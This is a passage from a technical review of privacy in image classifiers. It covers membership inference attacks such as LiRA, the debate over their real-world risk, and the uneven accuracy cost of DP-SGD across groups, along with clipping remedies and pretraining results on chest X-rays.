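| Target network | LiRA: TPR at 0.1% FPR | Class thresholds: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 1.38% | 0.41% |
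| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 2.50% | 8.92% |
| CIFAR-100, DP-SGD | 0.00% | 3.04% |

The last row matters for Aerni and colleagues' DP-SGD result because they attacked those networks only with LiRA, knowing of nothing stronger against a finished DP-SGD network. They used 63 shadow models instead of five, so their attack was probably far less limited. The benchmark also tuned its thresholds with the true membership labels, which may overstate the performance of a method that has a hundred thresholds to tune. Even so, testing with a second type of attack would make the evidence for DP-SGD's low leakage more convincing.

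### The case that the risk is overstated

Jebreel and colleagues consider membership inference a weak threat in practice, based on 61 combinations of attack and dataset from well-known papers.

- Overfitting: 37 combinations came with enough information to judge it. In 27 of these, the target's training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by more than ten points.
- Accuracy: 50 reported the target's test accuracy, and only 12 of these came within 5% of the best published result.
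- Precision: 16 of the 61 reached the required 95% when a tenth of the candidates were members.

No combination met these conditions while also keeping the attack cheap.

Jebreel and colleagues also question how much membership reveals. If a training set covers only part of a population, an attacker who knows a few details about someone cannot be sure that a matching record is theirs, and the person can plausibly deny it. If it covers the whole population, membership is already known. This argument is weaker for photographs than for records, because two people may share an age and postcode but rarely have the same face. It is also weaker when the subject of the dataset is sensitive, as with patients in an addiction programme. They acknowledge such cases, and note that the US standards body NIST and the UK's data protection regulator treat membership inference as a possible breach of confidentiality.

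*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, by the same researchers and Mona Khalil, provides experimental support. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, an ordinary network reached 98.7% test accuracy, and LiRA identified only 0.27% of its members at an FPR of 0.1%. LiRA's precision also depended heavily on how the threshold was chosen. When the researchers set it using the target's own membership labels, at an intended FPR of 0.001%, LiRA produced no false positives, so its precision was 100% whatever the share of members. With thresholds from shadow models, precision against regularised CIFAR-10 networks was much lower, as described earlier, and its standard deviation across targets was 35 percentage points when 1% of candidates were members.

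These figures are averages over ordinary images, so they do not resolve the objection about the most exposed ones. To show how much this matters, the table applies the precision formula to the rates that Aerni and colleagues measured at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Network and pictures attacked | TPR | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelaxLoss, random pictures | 2.2% | 71% | 18% |
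| RelaxLoss, canaries | 74.1% | 99% | 88% |
| DP-SGD (ε ≈ 3,558), canaries | 2.7% | 75% | 21% |

Jebreel and colleagues argue that when members are rare, an attack that flags a random picture as a member provides only weak evidence that it is one. If the picture is as unusual as the canaries, the evidence is strong even when only one candidate in a hundred is a member. This calculation assumes that the attacker can set the threshold accurately, which the shadow-model results show is difficult.

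Jebreel and colleagues' conditions are also open to dispute. They rate any attack that needs two or more extra networks as highly demanding computationally, which rules out LiRA from the start, although training 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 takes only about a day. Their accuracy condition requires about 94.5% on CIFAR-10, roughly what the undefended network of Aerni and colleagues achieved. All the defended networks fall short of that, which supports the complaint that researchers study networks nobody would deploy.

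The practical dispute is about how much accuracy to give up. Jebreel and colleagues call the accuracy lost to differential privacy unwarranted, and warn that even a 1% drop can have serious consequences in healthcare. In the experiment by Aerni and colleagues, low-noise DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 3.4 points compared with no defence and cut the TPR on canaries from 100% to 9.5%. Giving up another 2.8 points of accuracy reduced the TPR to 2.7%. Neither loss of accuracy would be worthwhile for traffic signs, but a developer working with photographs from an HIV study would have good reason to consider both.

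## Differentially private training and its unequal cost in accuracy

DP-SGD clips each image's gradient and adds noise, and both steps lower accuracy. Accuracy often drops more for some groups than for others, so private training can widen an existing accuracy gap. The size of this effect depends on the training settings, and researchers disagree about whether good settings remove the problem.

### Faces and handwritten digits

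Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) were the first to show this effect, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Differentially private training lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces, which widened the gap between the two groups. The paper plots the accuracy for each group, but its text does not state ε for this run. They generally aimed to keep ε below 10.

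The design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. The 5,000 test pictures had the same mix of skin tones as the training set, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned people, and each mistake lowered that group's accuracy by 1.2 points. The darker-skinned faces also came mainly from a different photo collection, UTKFace, so the unfamiliar style of photograph, as well as the group's rarity, may have reduced the network's accuracy on them.

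Two further experiments used groups and classes that were already unequal in size. In the first, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had a network estimate age from 60,000 faces and compared results across 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. The private network tended to do worse on the smaller combinations, and accuracy fell most where the ordinary network was already weakest. In the second, they sorted iNaturalist photographs into eight broad classes at ε = 4.67. The private network nearly matched the ordinary one on large classes such as birds (20,574 pictures), but did much worse on the smaller ones. Reptiles were fairly rare, but both networks still classified them well.

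To study the causes, Bagdasaryan and colleagues cut the number of training pictures of the digit 8 in MNIST from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on the 8 and 99% on the 2, which still had about 6,000 pictures. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, accuracy fell to 77% on the 8 and 98% on the 2. Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the 8 to 93%, a drop of four points, compared with 20 points for the two together. Because digits are classes, these results show what happens to a rare class and only suggest what happens to a group of people.

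Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε. With only 50 images of the digit 8, the network could not learn the digit at any ε below 10.

### Why the rarer pictures lose more

Suppose a batch contains 90 images from a large group and 10 from a small one, and the clipping norm is 1. The network already handles the large group fairly well, so each of its images has a gradient of length 1, all in the same direction. The small group's gradients have length 5 and point at right angles to the large group's. Clipping leaves the large group's gradients unchanged and cuts the small group's to a fifth of their length.

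| | Large group's total (east) | Small group's total (north) | Direction of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | 90 | 50 | 29° north of east |
| After clipping | 90 | 10 | 6° north of east |

The clipped step lowers the large group's loss as fast as before, but the small group's only a fifth as fast. The small group's gradients therefore stay large, and clipping keeps shrinking them. In the MNIST experiment, the average gradient of the rare digit was still about 110 after 60 passes through the data, versus 11 for the common digits.

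Noise makes this worse because it has the same size in every direction. A batch of 256 pictures contained about 28 examples of the digit 2 and between two and three of the digit 8. Clipping limited each example's gradient to a length of 1, so the summed gradient for a digit could be at most as long as its number of examples. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.8, so this sum was up to 35 times the noise for the 2 but only about three times for the 8. Without clipping, the gradients for the 8 had lengths above 20. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that this was enough to outweigh the noise, which would explain why noise without clipping did little harm.

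A group can have long gradients without being rare. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, found examples in two sets of census records (tables, not images). In the Adult dataset, men supply two-thirds of the records, yet private training lowered accuracy by 7.4 points for men and 2.8 for women. In a Dutch census with equal numbers of each, men lost 15.3 points and women 4.7, even though the model trained without privacy had been less accurate on women. In both datasets, the men's gradients were longer under private training. Xu and colleagues conclude that a group whose data are complex for the model can lose more accuracy than a smaller group whose data are simple.

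They also derived a limit on how far DP-SGD can distort a group's average gradient in one step. For a group k with b_k pictures in the batch, and a simpler kind of noise than DP-SGD's, the expected error is at most

(1/b_k) × C/ε + (1/b_k) × Σ max(0, ‖g_i‖ − C),

where C is the clipping norm and the sum runs over the group's gradients g_i. The first term comes from noise and the second from clipping. In the example above, the noise term is nine times as large for the small group, and the clipping term is 4 for the small group and 0 for the large one. A large group with long gradients would do well on the first term and badly on the second, as the men did in the census records.

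#### Borderline pictures and changes of direction

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, analysed the extra loss that each group suffers under private training, and likewise separated clipping from noise. To a first approximation, the clipping part for group a in one step is

η × ⟨g_a, g − ḡ⟩,

where η is the learning rate, g_a is the group's average gradient, and g and ḡ are the average gradients of all the data before and after clipping. The angle brackets denote the dot product. This is zero for the large group in the example and 2η for the small one.

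The noise part is proportional to C²σ² × Tr(H_a), where H_a is the matrix of second derivatives of the group's loss. Its trace measures how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. A random change to the weights does more harm where the loss curves more sharply.

Distance from the decision boundary therefore matters, as Demelius and colleagues note in their summary of the analysis. In logistic regression, for instance, the trace for an example x is p(1 − p)‖x‖², where p is the model's confidence. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a confidence of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%, noise harms a borderline example about 25 times as much as a confident one with the same norm ‖x‖. A group with many borderline pictures can therefore lose more accuracy than an equally large group with fewer. Some of the analysis assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have, but Tran and colleagues also checked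 their conclusions on networks.

Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that clipping causes unequal accuracy loss mainly by changing the gradient's direction. If clipping only shortened each step, a higher learning rate would compensate. But the change in direction keeps moving the network towards the large group's optimum, and the error accumulates.

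They tested this on MNIST with few pictures of the digit 8 and no noise. They trained one network with steps in the original direction but of the clipped length, and another with steps of the original length but in the clipped direction. The first reached 93.5% accuracy on the 8 and 99.0% on the 2, while the second reached 84.1% and 96.8%. This supports their claim for one small network and one dataset, but the test left out the noise that DP-SGD adds after clipping.

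#### The feature-to-noise ratio

Most of this theory describes one training step at a time or assumes a smooth, convex loss. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyze a simple convolutional network over a whole training run. In their data model, each image has one patch with a feature that identifies the class and another with only random noise. Each class has a common feature and a rare one, which define a majority and a minority group.

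The central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio, F = ‖u‖/σ_n, where ‖u‖ is the strength of a group's feature and σ_n is the standard deviation of the noise that DP-SGD adds. Xu and Chen prove an upper limit on each group's test loss. The part of it due to privacy is proportional to

1 / (Λ × γ × F), with Λ = C / (‖u‖ + σ_p√d).

Here γ is the group's share of the training set, σ_p is the strength of the noise in the images themselves, d is the number of values in a patch, and Λ is how much of a gradient remains after clipping. A group can therefore fare worse because its features are weak, clipping shrinks its gradients more, or it is small.

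Stronger features raise F but also lengthen the gradients, which lowers Λ. Multiplying out gives 1/(ΛF) = (σ_n/C) × (1 + σ_p√d/‖u‖), which shrinks as ‖u‖ grows, so a stronger feature helps overall. In Xu and Chen's synthetic data, the most favored group had a feature of strength 4 and 44% of the examples, and the least favored had strength 0.5 and 11%. With their σ_p of 0.2 and d of 100, the privacy term is about 13 times as large for the second group. The gap between the groups' measured losses did widen as the noise increased, but the factor of 13 does not predict its size, because the privacy term is part of an upper limit with unknown constants.

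There is less evidence from real images. On MNIST at ε = 3, the digits the private network misclassified tended to be badly written, which fits Feldman's account of rare subtypes. Xu and Chen also shrank CIFAR-10 pictures inside a border to imitate weaker features, and accuracy fell from 58% to 46% at the widest border. Shrinking the subject would make the task harder for a non-private network too, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of privacy noise. Neither test compared groups of people.

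### Whether tuning removes the harm

Feldman's argument implies that any private classifier must lose some accuracy on rare images. But repeated versions of the MNIST experiment gave very different losses at similar values of ε, so the privacy guarantee alone cannot explain how large the loss is.

| Experiment | ε | Digit 8, ordinary training | Digit 8, DP-SGD | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 6.23 | 97% | 77% | 20 points |
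| Xu and colleagues | 6.55 | 92.9% | 24.9% | 68 points |
| Esipova and colleagues | 5.90 | 84.3% | 26.3% | 58 points |

All three used the same clipping norm, the same noise multiplier and 60 passes through the data. But Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, a fifth of the rate Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose for best private accuracy. When Xu and colleagues raised the clipping norm from 1 to 5, the accuracy loss on the digit 8 fell from 68 points to 11. This did not change ε, because the noise grew in proportion. For gradients longer than 5, the change has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by five. Much of the 68-point loss therefore probably came from the network learning too slowly.

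Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) made the general case for tuning in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*. They argued that earlier researchers had taken a design suited to ordinary training, added DP-SGD, and blamed privacy for the result. They instead searched separately for the best ordinary model and the best private model, varying the network's depth, activation function, learning rate, clipping norm and other settings. All five of their datasets were tabular. The next table gives the largest difference in classifier AUC between any two groups defined by sex and race. Classifier AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones and is unrelated to attack AUC.

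| Dataset (records) | Ordinary training | DP-SGD with the ordinary settings | DP-SGD with its own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.126 | 0.223 | 0.184 |
| ACS Income | 0.255 | 0.350 | 0.223 |
| ACS Employment | 0.340 | 0.313 | 0.207 |
| LSAC (bar exam) | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.082 |

The tuned private model had a smaller difference than the ordinary model on three of the five datasets, a smaller equalized odds difference on four, and a smaller demographic parity difference on all five. Overall AUC usually fell by no more than about 0.01. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues concluded that DP-SGD does not systematically widen group differences, but left open whether this holds for images.

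Demelius and colleagues reanalysed these figures with significance tests and found a less clear pattern. Untuned private training had significantly widened the AUC difference on only two of the datasets, Adult and ACS Income, so tuning had less harm to remove than previously argued. Tuning removed it on ACS Income but not on Adult.

Demelius and colleagues then ran their own experiments at ε = 5 on four tabular and two image datasets. On CelebA, a small convolutional network classified faces by gender, and the two groups were people with and without eyeglasses. On MNIST, they removed about 90% of the 8s and compared that digit with the 2. On each image dataset, they tried 50 combinations of settings for ordinary training and 150 for DP-SGD.

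| Measure | CelebA: worse under untuned DP-SGD? | CelebA: did tuning help? | MNIST: worse under untuned DP-SGD? | MNIST: did tuning help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy gap | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Equalized odds difference | Yes | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Difference in classifier AUC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

On CelebA, tuning appears to reduce the harm when it is measured by classifier AUC, but not when it is measured by accuracy. Both results can be correct because AUC ignores the threshold that turns confidence into a label. A network may rank images well within each group while a shared threshold suits one group better than the other.

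Results on the tabular datasets were also mixed. Tuning narrowed the accuracy gap on Adult, LSAC and COMPAS, and on COMPAS it brought the gap back to the level of ordinary training. On the employment records, it improved none of the fairness measures. With only five runs per model, the experiments could have missed small improvements, and the many comparisons make a few false positives likely.

Demelius and colleagues provide the better evidence for image classifiers because they tested on images and measured accuracy directly. They still recommend tuning settings for the private network itself. Settings reused from ordinary training gave erratic results, while private networks tuned to similar accuracy also had similar gaps between groups. Because those gaps were similar, they expect little further gain from tuning for accuracy and fairness together. Their image networks were small and trained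 from scratch, so these results may not apply to larger or pretrained ones.

### The privacy cost of tuning

Tuning hyperparameters uses the private data again on every trial. Suppose a learning rate of 0.1 beats 0.01 only when one unusual photograph is in the training set. Publishing the chosen rate reveals something about that photograph, even if the final training run satisfies differential privacy. Borrowing settings from ordinary training has the same problem, because those settings were chosen without privacy protection.

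Santana de Oliveira and colleagues included the privacy loss from tuning. Their final training run had ε = 5, but they estimated another 20 for the repeated training in cross-validation and 2 for the search, for a total of 27. They therefore gave the untuned private model the full 27 for its single run, and it still performed worse than the tuned one. An ε of 27 puts no useful limit on an attacker, though adding up the values overstates the likely leakage. Demelius and colleagues cite tests in which tuning leaked hardly anything in practical settings. Their own ε of 5 leaves out tuning, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues also did not count repeated runs.

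One way to limit the privacy loss from tuning is to draw the number of trials at random, which makes it possible to calculate ε for the whole search. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, tuned several clipping methods this way. When the budget allowed very few trials, a method with one fewer setting could do better because it had less to tune. A remedy for unequal accuracy that needs extra tuning therefore has to improve results by more than the extra tuning worsens them.

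### Remedies that change the clipping

#### A separate clipping norm for each group

Xu and colleagues proposed DPSGD-F, which clips less severely in groups with long gradients. At each step it sets the norm for group k to

C_k = C₀ × (1 + r_k / r),

where r_k is the share of the group's gradients longer than a base norm C₀, and r is the same share over the whole batch. If 60% of a group's gradients exceed C₀ and 40% of all gradients do, the group's norm is 2.5 × C₀. The method adds noise to these counts too, because they come from private data, and it needs a group label for every training picture.

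The results on MNIST with few 8s, all at ε = 6.55, show the loss of accuracy relative to ordinary training.

| Method | All digits | Digit 2 | Digit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | 10.8 points | 7.1 points | 68.1 points |
| DP-SGD, C = 5 | 2.4 points | 1.5 points | 11.0 points |
| Reweighting by group size | 15.0 points | 15.1 points | 15.1 points |
| DPSGD-F, C₀ = 1 | 2.9 points | 2.8 points | 4.3 points |

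Compared with DP-SGD at C = 1, reweighting equalised the losses mainly by making the network much better at recognising the 8, but it also more than doubled the loss on the 2 and lowered overall accuracy. DPSGD-F nearly equalised the two losses at a much lower level. The fairest comparison for DPSGD-F is DP-SGD at C = 5, which had slightly higher overall accuracy but over twice the loss on the 8. That loss was still falling at C = 5, the highest value Xu and colleagues tried, so DP-SGD with a better-tuned C might have come closer to DPSGD-F.

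DPSGD-F equalises accuracy across groups by making their privacy less equal. The noise has to be large enough to guarantee the stated ε for the small group, which has the highest clipping norm, so every other group, including the large one, gets more protection than the stated ε guarantees. By Xu and colleagues' reasoning, a group with a third of the highest norm has an ε a third as large.

*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) proposes DP-SGD-S, a method that evens out privacy risk between groups but reduces accuracy further. On MNIST and UTKFace, DP-SGD lowered accuracy by about 2% compared with ordinary training, and DP-SGD-S lowered it by about another 2%.

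#### Scaling every gradient by the same factor

Esipova and colleagues designed DPSGD-Global-Adapt to keep the direction of each step without using group labels. It multiplies all gradients by C/Z, where Z is meant to be at least the length of the longest gradient in the batch. It still clips any gradient longer than Z to length C. The method raises or lowers Z based on a noisy count of unusually long gradients.

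In the earlier example, Z would be 5. The large group's total shrinks from 90 to 18 and the small group's total is 10, so the step again points 29° north of east. The small group's total was also 10 under ordinary clipping, and the noise has not changed. The method restores the balance by shrinking the large group's total, and training relies on a higher learning rate or more steps to make up for the shorter step length.

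They tested the method on CelebA with the task that Demelius and colleagues later reused. Eyeglasses appear in 12% of the pictures of men and 2% of the pictures of women. All the private networks had an ε of about 2.49.

| Training | Accuracy without glasses | Accuracy with glasses | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 89.7% | 6.1 points |
| DP-SGD | 86.5% | 74.0% | 12.5 points |
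| DPSGD-F | 91.8% | 79.7% | 12.1 points |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 94.2% | 84.5% | 9.7 points |

Global-Adapt recovered most of the accuracy that DP-SGD had lost in both groups and removed about half of the gap that DP-SGD had added between them. DPSGD-F raised accuracy by more than five points in each group but barely changed the gap, unlike in its own MNIST test. These networks used fixed settings, so part of the improvement could be due to poor settings for the DP-SGD baseline.

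Demelius and colleagues checked this by tuning both methods. They judged Global-Adapt unreliable overall because it was no better than DP-SGD on most datasets and measures. It did not narrow the accuracy gap on any of the four tabular datasets, but on the two image datasets, CelebA and MNIST, it had higher accuracy and a smaller accuracy gap than DP-SGD. It did not reduce the equalized odds difference on CelebA. It also rarely made results worse, so it is a reasonable first choice for an image classifier when group labels are unavailable.

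#### A floor under the clipping norm

Methods that adjust the clipping norm during training can favor the majority, because the norm shrinks as the network learns the common images and their gradients get smaller. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the average of data in which 60% of the points are 0 and 40% are 1, so the correct answer is 0.4. As the estimate approaches 0, most gradients become tiny and the clipping norm shrinks with them. Soon every point has the same small influence, whatever its distance from the estimate, so the estimate settles at the majority's value of 0.

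Their remedy, bounded adaptive clipping, stops the clipping norm from falling below a chosen minimum. On MNIST with few 8s and on Fashion-MNIST, it raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points compared with adaptive clipping without a minimum, and by 5 points compared with a tuned constant norm. On CelebA, where a network detected eyeglasses, no other tested method was better for both women and men. The method uses no group labels in training. It adds one setting to tune, the minimum, but fixing it at 0.1 came close to the best results in every experiment.

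The 10-point gain may overstate the advantage over Global-Adapt. Zhao and colleagues treat Global-Adapt as a form of adaptive clipping without a minimum, and in their tests the norm adjusted until about half the gradients exceeded 2.5 times its value. Esipova and colleagues intended Z to stay above nearly all gradients, which should protect rare pictures better. Zhao and colleagues report that their settings worked best on every dataset they tried, but a comparison using the original settings would be more convincing. The 5-point gain over a tuned constant norm does not depend on the settings used for Global-Adapt.

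#### Private training with a group-robust objective

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA only when combined with strong regularisation. The clipping and noise in DP-SGD also limit how closely a network fits its training images, so they might supply some of that regularisation. In 2022, Hansen and colleagues studied differential privacy alongside methods for reducing group disparities and, according to Demelius and colleagues, confirmed that DP-SGD affects accuracy unequally across groups in CelebA.

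Combining the two methods takes some care, because DP-SGD's guarantee depends on limiting each image's influence. If training triples the weight of a small group before clipping, the extra weight has no effect on gradients already longer than the clipping norm, because clipping cuts them back to the same length. If it triples the weight after clipping, the noise has to triple as well. Xu and colleagues' method reweighted after clipping, which lowered accuracy by 15 points. Group DRO also has to estimate each group's loss from private data, which uses part of the privacy budget.

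Group DRO, DPSGD-F and a mitigation method from Tran and colleagues all need group labels for the training images. Esipova and colleagues point out that collecting these labels adds a privacy risk if the data are stolen, and that some organisations may not be allowed to collect them. Global-Adapt and bounded adaptive clipping can train without group labels, but a developer still needs test images with group labels to check whether either method has narrowed the gap between groups.

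## Pretraining and better private training: when the gaps shrink

Most of the private networks that widened gaps between groups were small, trained from scratch, and much less accurate than ordinary networks. Since 2022, researchers have made private image classifiers far more accurate, first by modifying DP-SGD training and then by starting from networks pretrained on public images. Some report that the extra gap between groups largely disappears with these methods. Their best evidence comes from chest X-rays.

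### Five changes to DP-SGD

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, first trained a 40-layer Wide-ResNet, a residual network with unusually wide layers, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. They then added five changes one at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes above it, so the size of each gain depends partly on the order of the changes.

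| Training | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, batches of 256, no normalisation | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| + group normalisation | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| + batches of 4,096 | 73.4% | 70.0% |
| + weight standardisation | 74.7% | 71.2% |
| + 16 altered copies of each picture | 79.4% | 78.4% |
| + averaged weights | 81.5% | 79.7% |

Batch normalisation is a standard layer that rescales a network's internal signals by their mean and variance over the whole batch. This makes each picture's gradient depend on the other pictures in the batch, so clipping no longer limits one picture's influence. Deep networks train badly without any rescaling, so group normalisation replaces batch normalisation. It calculates the mean and variance within a single picture, over groups of its feature maps, so the picture's gradient doesn't depend on the others.

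Large batches dilute the noise that DP-SGD adds at each step. A batch of 4,096 spreads it over 16 times as many images as a batch of 256. The benefit is less than 16-fold because each image is also more likely to be in any given batch. That uses up the privacy budget faster, so the developer has to add more noise or take fewer steps.

Weight standardisation fixes the mean and spread of the weights that feed each unit of a convolutional layer. Together with group normalisation, it is an effective substitute for batch normalisation, especially with large batches.

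Ordinary data augmentation, with one random alteration per picture, lowered accuracy under DP-SGD. De and colleagues believe that it makes the gradients more variable, so that training needs more steps than the privacy budget allows. They instead made K altered copies of picture i, computed a gradient g_ij for each copy, and averaged these before clipping:

clip_C((g_i1 + g_i2 + … + g_iK) / K).

The picture still contributes at most C, so the noise can stay the same. Clipping each copy separately and adding the results would let one picture contribute up to K × C, and the noise would have to grow K-fold.

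The last change keeps a running average of the weights during training, which cancels some of the noise from individual steps. Averaging doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee already holds against an attacker who sees the weights after every step. It also cut the standard deviation of the results over five runs from 0.9 to 0.2 points.

The finished network was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on held-out ones. Its average memorisation was therefore about 0.02 by Feldman's approximation, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and colleagues attacked. Hassanpour and colleagues later measured how the same changes to training affect bias and attack AUC.

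On the official CIFAR-10 test set, a 16-layer network reached 79.5% accuracy at ε = 8. A 40-layer network, trained with batches of 16,384 and 32 copies of each picture, reached 81.4%. The previous best was 71.7% at ε = 7.5. Without privacy, both networks exceed 94%. At ε = 1, the better of the two reached only 56.8%, less than the 60.3% that an earlier method achieved with hand-designed image features.

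Klause and colleagues soon raised the result at ε = 8 to 82.5% by adding another form of normalisation, as De and colleagues note in a later version of their paper. Tang and colleagues first train the network on synthetic images generated by random processes. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) describes their method as the best on CIFAR-10 without public data, so the record under the same conditions should be at least 82.5%.

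*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, 88.17% at ε = 4. This is not comparable with the result from De and colleagues, who protect both images and labels, because the 2026 guarantee protects only the images and treats the labels as public.

### Starting from public images

Pretraining improves accuracy much more than any of these changes. The developer first trains a network without privacy on public images, then fine-tunes it on the private ones with DP-SGD. The network already has useful visual features, so it needs to learn less from the private data. When De and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose to 94.7% at ε = 1 and 96.7% at ε = 8. When ImageNet was the private dataset, training from scratch gave 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8, and pretraining on JFT-4B, Google's internal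 collection of four billion labelled images, raised it to 86.7%.

Pretraining may also reduce the need to memorise rare pictures, because features learned from public images can help the network infer their labels. This would help small groups only if those features suit their pictures.

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, applied the approach to four datasets, including CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which contain chest X-rays labelled with medical findings, and Places-365, which contains photographs of scenes. For the X-rays, they pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a public set of 14 million ordinary photographs. In this section, AUC means the classifier's AUC unless an attack is specified.

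| Private dataset | Public images | Measure | DP, ε = 8 | Same network, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | ImageNet-21K | AUC | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | ImageNet-21K | AUC | 79.5% | 81.1% |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | Accuracy | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Places-365 | JFT-4B | Accuracy | 58.2% | 60.8% |

At ε = 1, AUC was still 86.3% on CheXpert and 76.4% on MIMIC-CXR. The best published non-private results were 93.0% and 84.0%, but they came from ensembles or more complicated systems. Private training also took much more computation. Fine-tuning on CheXpert took 42 hours of processor time at ε = 8 and about one hour without privacy.

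### Group gaps in the chest X-ray networks

Berrada and colleagues measured each group's disparity as the AUC over all patients minus the AUC for that group. A positive value means the network ranks cases less well within the group than overall. On MIMIC-CXR they compared groups by sex, age, race and insurance type, and some combinations such as older women. CheXpert records only sex and age. They trained 20 private and 20 non-private networks for each dataset and averaged the results.

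At ε = 8, private and non-private networks had similar disparities. The differences in disparity varied more for small groups but averaged close to zero at every group size. On CheXpert, a line fitted to these differences showed no trend with group size. On MIMIC-CXR, the slope was slightly positive, and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. If the differences are private minus non-private, private training was slightly more favourable to small groups than to large ones, contrary to the rare-image argument.

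The detailed results are less favourable than this average. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest disparity between any group and the whole population grew as privacy tightened from ε = 8 to ε = 0.5. Compared with non-private networks, private ones had smaller maximum disparities by age and insurance but larger ones by race and sex. The claim that private training is no worse for groups therefore holds better on average, and at ε = 8, than across all attributes and privacy levels.

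Berrada and colleagues used AUC to avoid choosing a threshold for each diagnosis, and they acknowledge that AUC alone is not enough to judge fairness. A hospital has to choose a threshold, and one that suits most patients may miss more illness in one group. So equal AUC disparities don't rule out unequal diagnoses, as the CelebA results of Demelius and colleagues suggest.

### Whether weak networks explain the earlier gaps

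Berrada and colleagues argue that earlier studies mistook the effects of low accuracy for effects of privacy. Any network that has learned less tends to do badly on difficult classes, so a fair comparison would be between a private network and a non-private one with the same overall accuracy. Their table of earlier studies lists accuracy gaps of about 2.5% to 20% and the causes that researchers proposed, but not the networks' overall accuracy, so it can't be used to test this explanation.

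Their CIFAR-10 experiments do test it, though with classes instead of groups of people. A private network trained from scratch at ε = 8 reached 81% accuracy and had larger differences between classes than an ordinary network, which reached 93%. When they stopped ordinary training early, at about 80% accuracy, the differences were similar. They also tracked accuracy on cats, the worst class, throughout training at ε = 8, 16 and 50. At any given overall accuracy, the private networks did at least as well on cats as the ordinary one.

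This holds only when the classes are fairly balanced. Berrada and colleagues removed some of the cat images from the training set and, in a separate experiment, some of the car images, which are easier to classify.

| Share of the class kept | Cats: private network at ε = 8 | Cars: private network at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or 25% | Similar to an ordinary network of equal overall accuracy | Similar to an ordinary network of equal overall accuracy |
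| 10% | 0% accuracy on cats, about 75% overall | Much worse on cars than an ordinary network of equal overall accuracy |

With about 500 cats left, the private network never predicted "cat". It did worse on cars than an ordinary network with the same overall accuracy, so low overall accuracy cannot explain that result. The rare digit in the earlier MNIST experiments was about as under-represented, and darker-skinned people were even rarer in the face experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Weak training probably enlarged the gaps in those studies, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest that privacy noise would have harmed such small groups anyway.

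A developer would not deploy an ordinary network stopped at 80% accuracy if 93% were available, so the practical choice is between the private network and the ordinary one at 93%. Choosing the private network still means accepting lower average accuracy and larger differences between classes. Comparing networks at matched accuracy is useful because it suggests that making private networks more accurate would reduce those differences.

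Berrada and colleagues also trained 50 networks at each value of ε and found that the accuracy on each class varied so much between runs that the worst class was often unclear. In some runs at ε = 8, about 82% of the pictures the network labelled "cat" were cats, but it found only about 45% of all cats. Ordinary networks varied much less when their training was stopped at the same accuracy. Averaging the weights, the last of De and colleagues' changes, removed much of the variation. Earlier comparisons based on a few runs without averaging may therefore have reported some gaps that were partly due to chance. Such gaps still matter to users because a developer usually deploys only one network.

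The class that needs attention can also change with the privacy level. Excluding cats and birds, the worst class was deer at low ε and dogs above about ε = 4. A developer who chose a remedy at one ε would have to recheck it at another.

### Results from two German hospitals

In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) tested private training on 193,311 chest X-rays from a hospital in Aachen. They pretrained a nine-layer residual network on MIMIC-CXR and fine-tuned it to detect eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. The table shows the average AUC across the findings, in percent.

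| ε | All patients | Men | Women | Under 30 | 80 and over | Youngest minus oldest |
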